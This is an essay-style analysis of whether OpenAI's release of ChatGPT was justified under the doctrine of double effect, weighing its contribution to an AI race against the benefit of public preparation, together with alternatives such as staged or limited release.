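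OpenAI's supporters could also compare the release to a dangerous operation. A surgeon exposes her patient to some risk to spare him a greater one, and OpenAI wanted people to meet weak AI so that strong AI would not take them by surprise. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the surgeon chooses to impose the risk as her means of making the patient safer, rather than merely foreseeing it. She is justified because the operation lowers his overall danger and, normally, because he has agreed to it.

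The comparison therefore helps OpenAI only if early release made people safer, which is uncertain. Showing that the risk was unintended does not help its case. OpenAI also could not ask everyone for permission. The comparison works better for the small dangers of using a flawed chatbot, because they are part of the experience OpenAI wanted people to have, than for the danger of a race, from which people learned nothing they needed to know.

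Attitudes to risk matter too. Thomas Douglas, in another chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, imagines a scientist deciding whether to publish a finding. It has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a benefit worth 100 and an independent 50 per cent chance of leading to a harm worth −100. If she publishes, there is a 25 per cent chance of the benefit alone and a 25 per cent chance of the harm alone. In the remaining cases, both happen or neither does, and the total is zero. Publishing therefore has an average value of zero, the same as not publishing. Someone who cares only about averages would have no preference, but a cautious person would not publish, because the result might be −100. Such caution seems more reasonable when the harm could be irreversible and would mostly fall on other people.

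### Harm through other companies' decisions

OpenAI did not make Google hurry, and if competition weakened safety standards at other laboratories, it did so because people there decided to respond. Writers on *dual use*, research or technology that people can use for both good and harm, have studied a similar problem. A biologist who publishes a method for making better vaccines may also help someone make a weapon.

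Uniacke doubts that such cases are typical examples of double effect. The bad use is hard to predict and happens only if somebody else chooses it, whereas the bomber's own bombs kill the civilians. But she sees no reason in principle why the doctrine can't cover harm other people do. Her closest everyday example is a bartender who knows that, however careful he is, he will almost certainly one day serve someone who then drives drunk.

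She suggests that we are responsible for the harm another person does if we could reasonably foresee it and our act gave that person the means or opportunity to do it. We then have a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent it. Her account fits Microsoft's part in the race fairly well, since OpenAI supplied the technology for the new Bing. It fits Google's part less well, because Google already had its own language model. ChatGPT may have given Google an opportunity by showing that people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, but above all it gave Google a reason to hurry.

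Uniacke does not claim that these are the only conditions under which we are responsible, and giving someone a reason to act can sometimes be enough. Suppose that a newspaper starts to publish its stories within minutes. This gives its rivals no new equipment, but the editor can expect them to check their stories less carefully to keep up. If she foresaw this, she bears some blame when they print false reports, though less than the editors who relaxed their checks. The same seems true of OpenAI, since a company that threatens its rivals' business should expect even decent people to react. A biologist, by contrast, can hope that no reader of her work is a terrorist.

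Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen adapt the doctrine to companies, and use it mainly to decide what a company is responsible for. In their version, a company with legitimate aims and methods must consult the people its work affects, must not use harm as a means to those aims, and must be able to show that any harm is proportionate. It must also take active steps to prevent or reduce the harm, and show that it could not have achieved its aims with less harm. The duty to consult comes from a difference between business and war that another contributor, Deon Rossouw, points out. A company can usually talk to the people it may harm, whereas a general cannot discuss an attack with the people he is about to bomb. OpenAI could not have consulted everyone a race might affect, but it could have consulted governments and independent experts.

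This version also limits what we can blame a company for. In 2002, after a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning, campaigners wanted Statoil, a Norwegian oil company working in Nigeria, to protest. Bomann-Larsen thought Statoil was not complicit if it stayed silent, because its business had neither contributed to the sentence nor benefited from it. OpenAI is much more closely connected to the AI race than Statoil was to the sentence, because its own product seems to have helped start the race.

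Reichberg and Syse reject the excuse that if one company does not do something harmful, another will. They object that this excuse would make an act wrong only when nobody else was willing to do it, and that it ignores the options between doing harm and walking away. This is a good reply if the act is wrong in itself, like using child labour. It is less decisive about ChatGPT, where the harm depends partly on timing and a rival might soon have started the same race. But their point about other options still applies, because OpenAI could have released its chatbot differently.

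### The tests for the release of ChatGPT

The first of Mangan's conditions is easy to meet, since there is nothing wrong in itself with offering people a chatbot. The others, together with Walzer's requirement, leave three harder questions:

1. Was faster competition a side effect, or did OpenAI want it as an end or use it as a means? One way to approach this is to ask whether its plan to prepare society would still have worked if every rival had ignored ChatGPT.
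2. Did OpenAI look for ways to release its technology that were less likely to start a race, and was it willing to accept slower growth or less information from users in order to use them?
3. Was the expected gain in preparation important enough to warrant the expected danger, given how likely and how serious that danger was?

Each question concerns what OpenAI foresaw or could reasonably have foreseen in November 2022. If the release fails on any of them, the doctrine does not justify it, even if OpenAI sincerely wanted to protect the public. Its good intention might still reduce its blame. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon and others think the proper role of intentions is closer to this than to justifying an act.

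## Whether faster competition was a side effect or a means

Mangan's second and third conditions allow a bad effect only if the agent neither wants it nor uses it to produce the good one. Few of OpenAI's critics think it wanted a dangerous race for its own sake. More plausibly, the company found a race useful. A race might have helped it commercially, but could also have served its plan to protect people, for instance by alarming governments. If OpenAI was relying on that, the doctrine gives it no defence, even if protecting people was its final aim.

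Whether faster competition was a side effect or a means depends on what OpenAI believed and planned in November 2022. The later results of the race don't settle the question, because OpenAI may not have planned any useful ones and may have counted on others that never came.

### Two tests of what someone intends

Mangan's conditions don't explain what it is to intend an effect. *Plans and their Accomplishment* leaves that to a separate theory of intention, and philosophers have offered several.

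One is the failure test that Uniacke applied to the two bombers. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher Duff applies it to Barrett, a Victorian supporter of the Irish Fenians who set off a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. On this view, Barrett did not intend the deaths, even if he was certain they would happen, because his plan would have gone just as well if everyone had survived.

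Duff thinks that if Barrett was sure people would die, he killed them *intentionally*, although he did not *intend* to kill them, because he chose to explode the bomb despite a very strong reason not to. Barrett therefore still has to answer for the deaths. Someone who thinks a harm is only possible is at worst reckless, which means that she knowingly takes an unjustified risk. So even if the race was a side effect, OpenAI may have a lot to answer for, depending on how likely it thought a race was.

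The other test comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who says in *Two Faces of Intention* that people are planning creatures whose plans guide what they do later. We can therefore recognise an intention partly by how the agent adjusts her conduct. In his version of the two bombers, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes at length, the civilians are children in a school next to the munitions plant. Suppose that moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber, whose target is the school, has to cancel the troop movement or find out where the children have gone. Strategic Bomber, whose target is the plant, has no reason to do either, and may be glad that the children are safe.

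For OpenAI, the failure test is whether its plan would still have worked if every rival had ignored ChatGPT. Bratman's test is whether OpenAI would have tried to provoke Google if it had known in advance that Google would ignore ChatGPT. The second is easier to check, because any changes OpenAI made to provoke Google would have left evidence.

Neither test measures how decent the agent is. Di Nucci points out in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the usual story leaves out what the two bombers believe. If both think that either attack would weaken the enemy, Terror Bomber's fault may be only that she chose the much worse of two methods she expected to work. If Strategic Bomber doubts that killing children would help, she might have killed them deliberately had she believed it would. Similarly, if OpenAI did not rely on a race, the reason may be only that it never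 occurred to anyone there that a race could help. OpenAI would then satisfy the doctrine but deserve little credit for it.

### The problem of closeness

The failure test gives absurd results when two effects are very close together. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says he needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked, so by the failure test he does not intend their deaths. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

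Duff discusses a man who blows up a plane in mid-air for the insurance on its cargo. The passengers' deaths are not part of his reason for doing it, but surely he intends to kill them. Duff suggests that two effects are inseparable if nothing could prevent the second once the first happens. Certainty alone is not enough, since someone who drinks a bottle of whisky may be sure of a hangover without drinking in order to get one. Duff is unsure about this, and thinks some cases depend on a moral or legal decision about which acts to forbid.

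The problem arises for OpenAI because it wanted a great many people to notice AI, and millions can hardly take up a product without the maker's rivals noticing too. A critic might say that the public's attention and the race were one effect described in two ways. By Duff's criterion they were separate, because a decision could have intervened between them. Google's managers could have read about ChatGPT and decided to wait.

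But some of the competition was closer to what OpenAI intended. It wanted the economy to adapt to AI, and businesses adapt partly by buying AI products. A school can adapt by changing its homework without speeding up AI development, but a bank that adapts by paying for a chatbot also helps fund the next model. OpenAI can't easily claim that it intended the bank to adapt but not to spend the money.

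In Microsoft's launch of the new Bing, it is again hard to separate an act from its side effects. Duff describes Mr Steane, who made radio broadcasts for the Germans in the Second World War because they threatened his family. It is unclear whether helping the enemy was a consequence of his broadcasts or whether making them was itself helping the enemy. Similarly, when OpenAI supplied the technology for the new Bing, it was already taking part in a competition with Google, whatever Google did next. OpenAI therefore cannot call its own part in that competition a side effect, though it can still say this of acceleration, such as Google's decision to hurry its reviews.

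Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency avoids some of these difficulties because it does not depend on whether the agent intends the harm itself, but it is less favourable to OpenAI. The company deliberately involved ChatGPT's users in its plan, since using the chatbot gave them experience and gave OpenAI feedback. The number of users also impressed OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI's plan for these people therefore contributed to a danger that they now share, which looks like direct agency. OpenAI did not involve people who never used ChatGPT in this way, so its agency towards them was indirect. This implies that the users have the stronger complaint, although they chose to take part and got the benefits. That seems the wrong way round, which is a reason to prefer the ordinary distinction between means and side effects here.

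### Three ways the release could have worked

In the simplest version of the plan, public excitement causes both the adaptation and the race. People try ChatGPT and talk about it, which prompts teachers, employers and ministers to think about AI and rival companies to hurry. If every rival had ignored the launch, schools would still have had to deal with chatbot essays, and OpenAI would still have had its reports from users. If OpenAI had heard that Google planned no response, it would have had no reason to provoke one, and some reason to be relieved, because the public would have had longer to learn. The race is therefore a side effect here, and the release meets both conditions.

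Now suppose OpenAI thought that a popular chatbot would only amuse people, but that governments would act when they saw large companies racing to build something none of them fully understood. The release would then protect the public by starting a race. If Google had ignored ChatGPT, governments would not have acted and the plan would have failed. OpenAI would then have had a reason to goad its rivals, perhaps by boasting about how far ahead it was. The race is a means, so the release fails the third condition.

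The race did alarm people, and the open letter of March 2023 cited an out-of-control race when it called for a pause. But that doesn't show that OpenAI planned to cause alarm, and neither its launch post nor its February 2023 statement gave alarm about a race as a reason for release. Alexander's fire alarm argument in Astral Codex Ten is similar, but in it a frightening incident, rather than a race, alerts governments, and he was only guessing at how OpenAI might reason.

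A company with this plan had no obvious way to make governments believe there was a race except by starting a real one. Saying that it needed only the belief, and not the race itself, would therefore be no better an excuse than that of Bennett's bomber.

An effect can also fall between a side effect and a means. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) explains the philosopher Frances Kamm's distinction between acting *in order that* an effect occurs and acting *because* it will occur. In her Party Case, a host wants to have fun but won't give a party if he has to clean up alone. He gives the party because he expects his guests to feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

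OpenAI could have reasoned like the host. It may have wanted to give people experience of AI, but worried that a friendly chatbot would make them complacent. It may then have decided to launch the chatbot because it expected a race to worry governments enough to correct this. In that case, it would have acted partly because a race would follow, but not in order to start one.

Whether this helps OpenAI depends on how we describe its end. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) follows Kamm in separating intended effects from effects that motivate an action, and it defines intention strictly. An agent intends an effect if it is her end, or if she believes it belongs to the causal sequence that will lead to her end. If OpenAI's end was for people to gain experience, the race lay outside that sequence and only removed an objection. If its end included regulation, and it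 expected the race to produce that regulation, the race was part of the sequence and OpenAI intended it. The February 2023 statement mentions both experience and regulation. Kamm's example also involves only a trivial harm, a guest's sense of debt. And a company that would not have launched without a race is no longer treating the race as something to avoid, which is hard to reconcile with Walzer's requirement to minimise harm.

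The third possibility is that the race used up the time OpenAI hoped to provide. Critics complain, in Alexander's phrase, that fun chatbots "burn timeline". The causes are the same as in the first version, except that the race also brings dangerous AI forward by more than the release brought forward public awareness of it.

Here the race is not a means, because the plan would have gone better without it. The release therefore meets the second and third conditions, but it is the worst of the three for the public. If the driver from the earlier example speeds and crashes, she may get her passenger to hospital later than if she had driven normally. She did not use the crash as a means, but her wish to help him cannot justify the speeding, because the speeding did not help him. If early release left society with less useful time, it would fail the fourth condition, because there would be no gain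 in time to weigh against the danger.

This version also raises a problem about what OpenAI believed. People can't sincerely try to give others more time by doing something they are confident will leave them with less. If OpenAI had expected the race to use up all the time gained, giving society time could not have been its reason for the launch. Its defenders therefore have to say that it expected a smaller race or none. That would make its stated aim sincere, but it would expose OpenAI to the charge that it was careless.

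### Short timelines and the compute overhang

A footnote to the February 2023 statement complicates the view that OpenAI wanted to avoid faster progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reproduces the footnote on a discussion forum. In it, Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the *takeoff*, meaning the move from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, could be slow or fast. Of the four combinations, "many of us" at OpenAI thought the safest was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

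He gave two reasons for preferring AGI to come soon. Short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination", and they seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a *compute overhang*. A compute overhang is a stock of unused computing power that could let AI capabilities jump once somebody finds the right method.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone discovers how to build AGI when the method needs every advanced chip in the world. To make the system ten times larger, its owner must wait for factories to make ten times as many chips, which takes years and is hard to hide. If the discovery instead comes fifteen years later, when the same method needs only a hundredth of the world's chips, the owner could make the system a hundred times larger as soon as it acquired the rest.

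In his reconstruction of the argument, Alexander adds that research matters as well as chips. If people do a lot of AI research now, they will probably find most of the easy improvements, and further progress will then depend on buying more computers. If they do little, an AI slightly smarter than people could find those improvements itself and quickly become much smarter.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that coordination would be easier if AGI came soon, because only a handful of companies were then building the most advanced systems. All were Western, and most recognised the dangers. Their need for huge amounts of computing also made them easy to identify. If AGI took longer, there might be more companies, some of them less cautious or in countries less willing to cooperate.

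According to the essay, long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer still if we could choose them. But a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, so it may be worth giving up some time before the takeoff to gain time during it. One commenter guessed that waiting six months now would mean losing three months during the takeoff. Hurrying would then be worthwhile only if a month during the takeoff was worth more than twice as much as a month before it. Another commenter guessed that time during the takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research.

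A more basic objection in the comments is that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. The speed of a takeoff depends mostly on the technology, but companies have some power to make AGI come sooner. OpenAI might therefore get the short timelines without the slow takeoff that was supposed to make them safe.

Short timelines could also mean a *larger* overhang. If AGI arrives while companies are spending a small part of what they could, its developer can raise more money and buy or rent many more chips. The footnote's reasoning holds only if the supply of chips is already close to its limit, or if delay would add unused chips faster than companies could use them.

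ChatGPT made both of Altman's reasons less convincing. Companies that are racing find it harder to agree to slow down, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that its claim about low overhang may not hold if the race intensifies. Alexander also reported that the safety researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing systems. One of them thought the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

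### Wanting AGI sooner without wanting a race

The footnote matters to the doctrine of double effect because it describes how acceleration could have been a means rather than a side effect. If OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to attract money and research that would make AGI come sooner, and wanted AGI sooner so that the takeoff would be slow, then that part of its plan depended on AGI arriving earlier.

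But even if OpenAI intended to bring AGI forward, the race between firms could still have been a side effect. A company can bring AGI forward by doing more research itself while its rivals carry on as before. By the footnote's reasoning, that would be better than a race because coordination would be easier. If Google had ignored ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had no need to provoke it, unless OpenAI was counting on Google's investment as well as its own.

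This distinction would give OpenAI only a partial defence. Making powerful AI arrive sooner is one of the two harms that make up acceleration, and if OpenAI aimed to do that, it could not excuse the harm as a side effect it merely foresaw. It would have to argue that, like a surgeon, it deliberately imposed one risk to remove a greater one. That argument would depend on whether earlier AGI is safer, a claim that even the two outsiders who set out the case for it did not fully accept.

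The footnote is weak evidence that OpenAI had such a plan. "Many of us" may not include the people who decided to launch ChatGPT, and Altman published the footnote almost three months after the launch. People can also think an outcome is safest without trying to bring it about. In its documentation for GPT-4, published the month after the footnote, OpenAI gave concern about acceleration as one reason for its long period of safety work before release.

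Altman's later conduct also makes it doubtful that the overhang argument guided the company. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that this contradicted the footnote. More chips would give more computing power to whoever found the next method, enlarging the overhang that Altman had given as a reason for wanting AGI soon. Lovely did not expect him to raise the full sum, but noted that even one per cent of it would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

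A defender could reply that an overhang consists of *unused* computing power. If developers put every new chip to work immediately and learn from the systems they train on it, progress may stay gradual. This is a reasonable point, but when somebody finds a better method, the owner of a chip that runs a chatbot can switch it to the new system, unless the chip is too specialised to run it.

By Bratman's test, somebody who intends to keep the overhang small should rule out plans that would enlarge it, just as Terror Bomber rules out the troop movement that would empty the school. Altman apparently pursued such a plan. He may have changed his mind since writing the footnote, as Lovely allowed, and the chip plans came too late to prove what OpenAI intended in 2022. But if the overhang argument never guided OpenAI's decisions, the company did not release ChatGPT to reduce the overhang, and the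 footnote is no evidence that earlier AGI was one of its means. Lovely's objection damages OpenAI's credibility, but it also makes acceleration easier to classify as a side effect.

The most plausible reading of OpenAI's protective plan is therefore the first, in which public excitement caused both adaptation and the race. It meets the second and third conditions without depriving the plan of its benefit, and it best fits the February 2023 statement, which mentions an unsafe race only as a danger. In its older charter, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI also expressed concern about a late-stage race to AGI. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. The promise required nothing of OpenAI in 2022, when no project had come close by the charter's standard. But OpenAI helped Microsoft challenge Google ten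 weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, which is harder to reconcile with regarding a race as an unwelcome side effect.

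## What OpenAI foresaw and what less harmful releases were open to it

Even if the race was only a side effect of releasing ChatGPT, Walzer's requirement obliged OpenAI to give something up to reduce the danger. How much it should have given up depends on how clearly it could foresee that danger. OpenAI could foresee it far more clearly when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023 than when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

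### November 2022

*Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, reports that nobody in the staff betting pool guessed more than 100,000 users. Hao and Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, but the passage Willison quotes attributes this story to only one. The launch was so quiet that many employees who hadn't worked on it, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had happened. The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke inside the company, and employees put it on laptop stickers.

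The low guesses are believable because OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely, and ChatGPT was a version of it that anyone could talk to. If selling access to such models for about two years had not set off a scramble among the big technology companies, OpenAI might not have expected a free demonstration to do so.

Still, the pool is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders foresaw. The people who placed the bets may not have been the ones who decided to launch. A bet also records only someone's best guess, so an employee who bet on 50,000 users could also have thought there was a one in twenty chance of a million.

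Suppose a concert promoter expects 200 people at a hall with one narrow exit. If 2,000 come and there is a crush, she isn't excused because she expected a small crowd. She should have considered what would happen if more people came, and she could have capped ticket sales at 200.

OpenAI should have asked the same question, and the answer was much easier to predict than ChatGPT's popularity. Google depended on its search engine and already had a language model, while Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had a search engine far behind Google's. A chatbot that millions of people liked was bound to interest both companies. OpenAI had also thought about races before, though its charter dealt only with a race in the last stage before AGI. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had a chatbot called Claude in 2022 but did not release it to the public, apparently in part because it feared setting off this kind of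 competition.

A careful company would therefore have seen that a race was possible, even if it could not have predicted how quickly one would start. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI saw this. If nobody did, the company was careless but did not knowingly take the risk.

### February and March 2023

By late February 2023, OpenAI had seen how its rivals reacted to its releases. That month, it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment, accepting that its own releases could make a race worse.

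OpenAI promised to change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but it didn't say how much racing would be too much or who would decide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term *costly signal* for a statement or action that will harm the sender if the sender doesn't follow through. OpenAI's promise was hardly a costly signal, because without a threshold it would be hard to show that the company had broken it. The statement also doesn't prove that OpenAI had foreseen the race in November, since by February the race was already in the news.

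OpenAI went further in March in its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the new model. A short section defines *acceleration risk* as the risk that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward the arrival of more powerful AI, each of which OpenAI thought would make AI more dangerous to society. The spread of bad norms can be hard to notice. In thezvi's example, if companies get into the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready, each company's decision affects what the others do next.

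OpenAI did months of safety work partly because of this risk. It also recruited expert forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the GPT-4 launch might affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

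OpenAI wrote that recent launches had taught it that quieter publicity could have only a limited effect, especially when a product gave people new abilities that were easy to use. This description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not name it. OpenAI expressed no such doubt about the further delay, and did not explain why it decided against it.

A separate study of GPT-4's effect on international stability found that its most likely effect was to increase demand for competing products in other countries. OpenAI also listed many conditions that could speed up AI development, such as government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and scientists' exchange of practical knowledge. OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental, but increased demand is a simple way for a product to start a race, since companies have a reason to build what they see customers want.

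OpenAI did not publish the size of the effects that the forecasters predicted. This matters because a six-month wait would be hard to justify if it reduced acceleration by one per cent, but much easier to justify if it cut acceleration in half. OpenAI also did not say when the forecasters did their work. They compared the publicity for GPT-4 with that for GPT-3, not ChatGPT, so they may have answered before ChatGPT came out. If so, OpenAI was already studying how a launch could cause a race when it launched ChatGPT, and it would be hard to believe that nobody there had thought ChatGPT might cause one. However, OpenAI may have chosen GPT-3 just because it was the previous numbered model.

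Versions of the system card differ on how long the safety work lasted. A passage that readers copied onto a discussion forum gives eight months, while the PDF on OpenAI's website and the copy attached to GPT-4's technical report both give six. The two six-month versions have a footnote, missing from the forum's version, saying that some safety work began earlier, on unfinished versions of the model. OpenAI probably changed eight to six and added the footnote to account for the difference. Neither figure is exact, because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release.

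It is less clear how much of this time was a delay, because OpenAI would have needed some of it just to make a product it could sell. Models like GPT-4 go through two stages of training, and "finished training" probably refers to the first, in which they learn to predict text. In the second, they learn to give answers that people prefer, which makes them more useful as well as safer.

### What the alternatives would have cost

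OpenAI had several less harmful options, though some of them would have given people less experience of AI.

| Option | Cost to OpenAI | Adaptation lost | Did OpenAI use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter launch | Fewer users | Much of the public's notice, if it worked | For ChatGPT, but it failed |
| Private briefings for governments | Small, apart from leaks | Ordinary people's experience, if briefings replaced release | Not publicly known |
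| Agreement with rivals | Some freedom to compete | Little, if weak systems still came out | No public agreement before ChatGPT |
| Waiting for a rival, as Anthropic did | Its lead and its publicity | Notice, for as long as everyone waited | No |
| Staged release | Slower growth | Some early experience | For GPT-2, but not ChatGPT |
| Limited access | Growth above the limit | Experience of people outside it | For testing GPT-4, but not ChatGPT |
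| Six-month delay | Revenue and perhaps its lead | Up to six months' notice for ChatGPT, very little for GPT-4 | Not for ChatGPT, and no further delay for GPT-4 |

The quiet launch of ChatGPT deserves little credit as a precaution. OpenAI may have kept it quiet only because it expected little interest. And if the launch had stayed quiet, it wouldn't have served the aim of preparing society, since people can't adapt to something they haven't heard of.

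OpenAI had more control over the Microsoft launch ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. It supplied the technology for that launch, at which Nadella announced a race, and could have pressed Microsoft to make it later or less combative. OpenAI might have lost some goodwill and money by doing so, but teachers and ministers would have been no less prepared, because they already had ChatGPT.

### Governments and rivals

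OpenAI could have shown officials its technology privately before releasing it. GPT-4 had finished training in August, and an official who spent an afternoon with it that autumn would have learned more about what was coming than one who tried the weaker, public ChatGPT in December. Neither OpenAI's launch post nor its February statement mentions such briefings, though there might be no public record of private meetings.

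A private demonstration can give officials the first-hand experience that OpenAI has argued makes people better partners in the debate about AI. A better argument for public release is that politicians often act only when voters care, and voters knew little about language models in 2022. Private briefings would therefore have been a useful addition to public release but a poor substitute for it.

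OpenAI could also have sought an agreement with its rivals. In February 2023 it suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. An agreement before ChatGPT could have been much less ambitious, such as a promise by each company not to shorten its safety reviews in response to a rival's product launch.

Such a promise would have done the public no harm and OpenAI very little, but the companies would have had trouble checking that everyone kept it. Competition law might have prevented them from fixing launch dates together, though a common safety standard would have been easier to defend. Google might also have refused. But Walzer's requirement is only that an agent make a serious attempt, and OpenAI had more to offer its rivals before the launch than after it, when they were already trying to catch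 up.

OpenAI's charter doesn't fill this gap. Its promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project typically applies once that project has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. By then, years of competition might have weakened everyone's safety standards.

### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company let selected researchers use Claude from 2022, before it sold access to the model. Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, later co-wrote the CSET paper on costly signals, which contrasts this decision with the release of ChatGPT. She and her co-authors wrote that Anthropic delayed Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, which they thought showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

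The paper classes Anthropic's delay as an *installment cost*, which the sender bears gradually in the future. A company that holds back a product keeps losing customers and attention it could have had. Walzer looked for this kind of sacrifice in the bomber who flies lower. The delay doesn't prove Anthropic's motives, since a small company might also wait because its product is unfinished or it can't yet serve many users.

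In the comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one participant thought it unclear whether holding Claude back had done much to prevent racing. Another replied that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, the wave of hype would not have come for at least a while, because Anthropic was not releasing Claude. Both may be right, since Anthropic's restraint may have achieved little because OpenAI did not hold back too.

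One commenter in the discussion ranks choices by how much they speed up AI development. Not building a system speeds it up least, followed by building one in complete secrecy, letting competitors learn about it, creating hype with demonstrations, and finally releasing it to the public with hype. This is only one person's opinion, but it is useful because it identifies choices between secrecy and a public launch.

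OpenAI could not simply have copied Anthropic by waiting for a rival to release first, because that works only if some rival is willing to. If every company had waited, the public would have had no notice. OpenAI could have set a date after which it would release its chatbot anyway, but that would have been an ordinary delay.

Anthropic also may not have followed its policy consistently. Another participant in the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front of AI development but not lead it, to avoid speeding up a race. The participant thought Claude was nevertheless better than any publicly available system when it came out. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually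 help anyone" if rivals kept going. That is a reason to prefer agreements to lone restraint, but Kaplan was speaking after more than three years of competition. In November 2022, a company that held back had less of a race to fall behind in.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI had released an earlier language model, GPT-2, more cautiously. It withheld the full version and gave a few news organisations limited access to a demonstration (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication urged the company in an open letter to release the model.

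If OpenAI had spread the release of ChatGPT over nine months, as it did with GPT-2, it would have finished at the end of August 2023. The public would have had less early experience with ChatGPT, though probably enough to start a debate. OpenAI would have grown more slowly, and somebody else would have been more likely to launch first.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump.

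Brundage, who helped plan the release of GPT-2, rejected this account. He said none of OpenAI's caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in steps, sharing what it learned at each one, and many security experts had thanked it. He considered this an early example of iterative deployment. He also worried that the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that people who wanted to wait would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without that evidence, he feared, OpenAI would "just keep shipping".

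Brundage has the better argument because he was there and could say what the staff had discussed, whereas OpenAI gave a theory of why it had been cautious. His account also fits the reasons OpenAI gave in 2019. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI worried that people would use large models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, which doesn't require AGI to arrive suddenly or at all.

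The absence of any disaster doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because OpenAI had to decide without knowing the outcome. thezvi points out that critics wanted OpenAI to let anyone download the full model before people understood what it might do. OpenAI could not have taken it back if people had misused it.

But GPT-2's staged release is an imperfect precedent for ChatGPT, because it was meant to prevent misuse, not a race. The secrecy also attracted publicity. Under the ranking in the discussion of Claude, demonstrating a product to journalists while withholding it from the public might be one of the worst choices. A staged release of ChatGPT would have needed to avoid making the chatbot seem too powerful for the public to see.

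Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. ChatGPT was a modest technical step from GPT-3.5, so it fits this description quite well, yet it caused a far greater reaction. OpenAI had increased the power of its models gradually but opened this one to the whole public at once. It could have added users gradually too.

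### Limiting the number of users

Limiting the number of users might have been OpenAI's best option in November 2022. If its staff really expected no more than 100,000 people in the first week, a waiting list that admitted 100,000 would have let in everyone they expected. Within days, the company learned that it had badly underestimated demand. Since it ran ChatGPT on its own servers, it could have stopped accepting new users then and added more over the following months.

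Even if OpenAI had limited the number of users, rivals would still have found out how good the chatbot was, because one Google engineer with an account could have shown it to everyone else. But Google already had a comparable model, so it was probably worried more by ChatGPT's popularity than by its quality, and a limit would have made that popularity less dramatic. A long waiting list might also have caused excitement, since people like things that are hard to get, but it would not have given ChatGPT millions of regular users whom Google could fear losing.

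Limiting the release to a hundred thousand users would have given the public less experience with the technology, but still most of the warning. Those users would probably have included many teachers, journalists and officials, whose reports would have reached many more people. OpenAI could also have reserved places for schools and public agencies, which needed to adapt sooner than casual users did.

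OpenAI would have received less feedback, and it has always emphasised how much it learns from users. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) claims that deployment taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. The release of ChatGPT provides some support for this, because OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts. In internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding claims that went beyond a text it had been given.

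However, OpenAI did not say how much of this improvement came from ChatGPT's users, or whether 100,000 of them would have provided enough data. It had also learned a good deal about GPT-4 before releasing it. Starting in August 2022, more than 50 outside experts in subjects from chemistry to education helped test the model. They found dangers that OpenAI then reduced, although it warned that such testing could not find everything.

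Two recent cases suggest that companies can learn a lot from limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some of the company's staff use a model built for long tasks. This revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI presented this as an example of the value of iterative deployment, although the public had not used the model.

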